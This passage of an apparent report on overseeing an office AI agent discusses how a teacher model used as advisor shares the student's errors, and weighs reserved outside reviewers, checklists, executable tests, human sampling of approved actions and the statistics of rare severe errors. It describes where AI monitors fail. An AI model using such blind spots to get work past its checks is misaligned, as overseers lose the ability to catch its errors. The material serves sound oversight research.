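Shared lineage therefore accounts for 20 of the 25 points, and A's weaker checking accounts for the other 5. With about 200 errors from each student, the margin of error on k is about 7 points. If B had learned from A's outputs, the estimate would probably be too low.

Training a second agent is expensive, but the same labels can be used for both agents if they face the same decisions. A firm that can't train a second agent can still compare the two advisors on its own agent's errors. It will then know which advisor to use, but not how much of the difference between them comes from lineage.

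A developer can also plant an error in a teacher, as Li and colleagues did. The developer would train one student on this teacher and another on an unaltered one, then have the altered teacher and an unrelated advisor review both students' work. Software can do the labelling because the developer knows exactly what the error looks like. But a recently planted error might be easier or harder for a teacher to recognise than a false belief it picked up in pretraining, so the result may not carry over to the invoice rule.

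### Changing the teacher or the checker

If the test shows that shared lineage does a lot of harm, the developer can use a different teacher for the most sensitive tasks. Google DeepMind's experiments, described earlier, suggest that replacing a small part of the training answers can remove a habit. Using a different teacher might also improve the agent. In 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that a strong student gained more from a weaker teacher's answers on tasks where student and teacher differed more.

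The developer has to know which tasks are sensitive, and may need permission to train on another company's outputs. The new teacher also makes its own mistakes, and if the old teacher remains the advisor, it may flag the agent's correct retention date as wrong.

A developer can also keep one capable model out of the agent's training and use it as a check. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested outside reviewers on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. Run logs indicate that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by an outside model found 56.7%.

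However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, regardless of its lineage. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the model that had written the work. Some of the data are also doubtful. Song excluded one set of same-model reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, and the remaining same-model records don't include the raw responses. The errors were planted in the text, so the study doesn't show how well an outside model catches the writer's natural errors.

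The reserved model should therefore be strong as well as different. A developer could narrow the choice by comparing candidates' written solutions with the agent's, which requires no answer key. Lu and colleagues converted each solution into a vector (a list of numbers) and measured how similar the vectors' directions were. The reserved model should also have a different base architecture from the agent's, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models with the same architecture tend to share errors.

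Reserving a model means the developer gives up a good teacher and pays for a second model at run time. The developer must also keep the reserved model's verdicts and comments out of all later training data. The benefit may shrink over time, since Goel and colleagues found that models from different companies make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

### Giving the same advisor more to work with

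A firm that keeps the teacher as its advisor can change how it checks work. *VeriHarness* (2026), a system for checking long tasks, explains why a model can find errors in work by a copy of itself. The checker can concentrate on one claim at a time, look up a source or redo a calculation. It can also compare several attempts at the same task and investigate where they differ. At the accounting firm, comparing attempts might reveal the mix-up between Harmon and Harman if the agent got the name right on another attempt. It wouldn't expose the invoice rule, because that rule gives the same date every time.

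Asking the advisor to list problems before it gives a verdict also encourages this focused checking. In the critique study described earlier, a teacher could often name errors in a student's solution that it followed when continuing that solution. The request adds little more than some text and a short delay. But a teacher that treats the invoice rule as correct may list no problem with the date, or may raise a correct objection and then reject it. An advisor told to find problems may also object to more correct actions, so the developer should measure misses and false alarms again after adding this step.

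Outside records can correct the advisor's mistaken belief. If the advisor must quote the retention rule and the date work ended, it has evidence against its usual answer. This requires giving the advisor access to confidential files and keeping the rule up to date. The remedy fails when the file doesn't show when work ended, or when the advisor quotes the right rule but still applies its usual wrong one.

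An executable test can stop the error without relying on the advisor's judgement. For example, a few lines of code could block any deletion less than six years after the recorded end of work. The test would work for every client with a correct date on file, but it covers only this one rule. A person also has to write or check it, because the advisor might write code that counts from the last invoice instead.

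One way to reduce this risk is to have a model express the requirement in two very different formal languages and compare the results. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested this on two sets of programming tasks. Using two languages instead of one language twice lowered the rate at which wrong versions matched from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set and from 10.1% to 5.7% on the other. Many matching errors remained, and a model that misinterprets the requirement will probably write it wrongly in both languages.

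People can also write checklists based on past failures. *VeriHarness* uses such checklists to catch requirements that every attempt left out. A single line telling the advisor to count from the end of work might be the easiest fix for the invoice rule, but someone must first discover the mistake.

### Reviewing what the advisor approved

Human review can find such mistakes if it includes actions the advisor approved. Suppose the advisor approves about 9,700 of the 10,000 actions, and 200 of those misapply the invoice rule. A random sample of 200 approved actions would contain about four of these errors, with less than a 2% chance of containing none. At five minutes per action, the review would take about 17 hours. Reviewing every action the advisor flagged would take longer and find none of these errors.

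Catching four errors out of 200 saves few individual files, but once a reviewer recognises the pattern, the firm can search for other affected clients, add a test and correct the training data. The firm must keep copies of deleted files until the review is over so that reviewers can inspect them.

This works only if the reviewers know the rule and look closely. Reviewers who see hundreds of correct approvals may start approving everything, so they should decide what to do with each file before seeing the agent's answer. The firm can test their attention by mixing in a few cases with known errors.

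### Errors too rare to measure

None of these measurements provides much information about rare, severe errors. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), for example, compared three automated ways of matching classical texts with their translations. Two of the methods made 127 and 59 minor errors, a clear difference, but only 14 and 9 major errors, too few to establish that one was better. The third method made 6 major errors. The number of major errors also depended on which model was judging.

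Suppose the office agent wrongly deletes a client's entire archive once in every 10,000 actions. A test with 4,000 actions would have a 67% chance of containing no such error. If the test did contain one and the advisor caught it, that would be almost no evidence that the advisor would catch the next one. To be 95% confident that the advisor misses fewer than 5% of these errors, the firm would need to see it catch 59 out of 59. Finding 59 errors at this rate would take about 590,000 labelled actions.

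The firm could write 59 severe cases by hand, which would at least expose an advisor that fails on obvious ones. But the writers can include only dangers they have thought of, and the agent's real errors may be harder to recognise. For actions like these, limiting the damage may be more useful than refining the estimate. If the firm keeps every deleted archive for a year, it can recover from a wrong deletion that both the agent and the advisor considered correct, as long as someone notices in that time.
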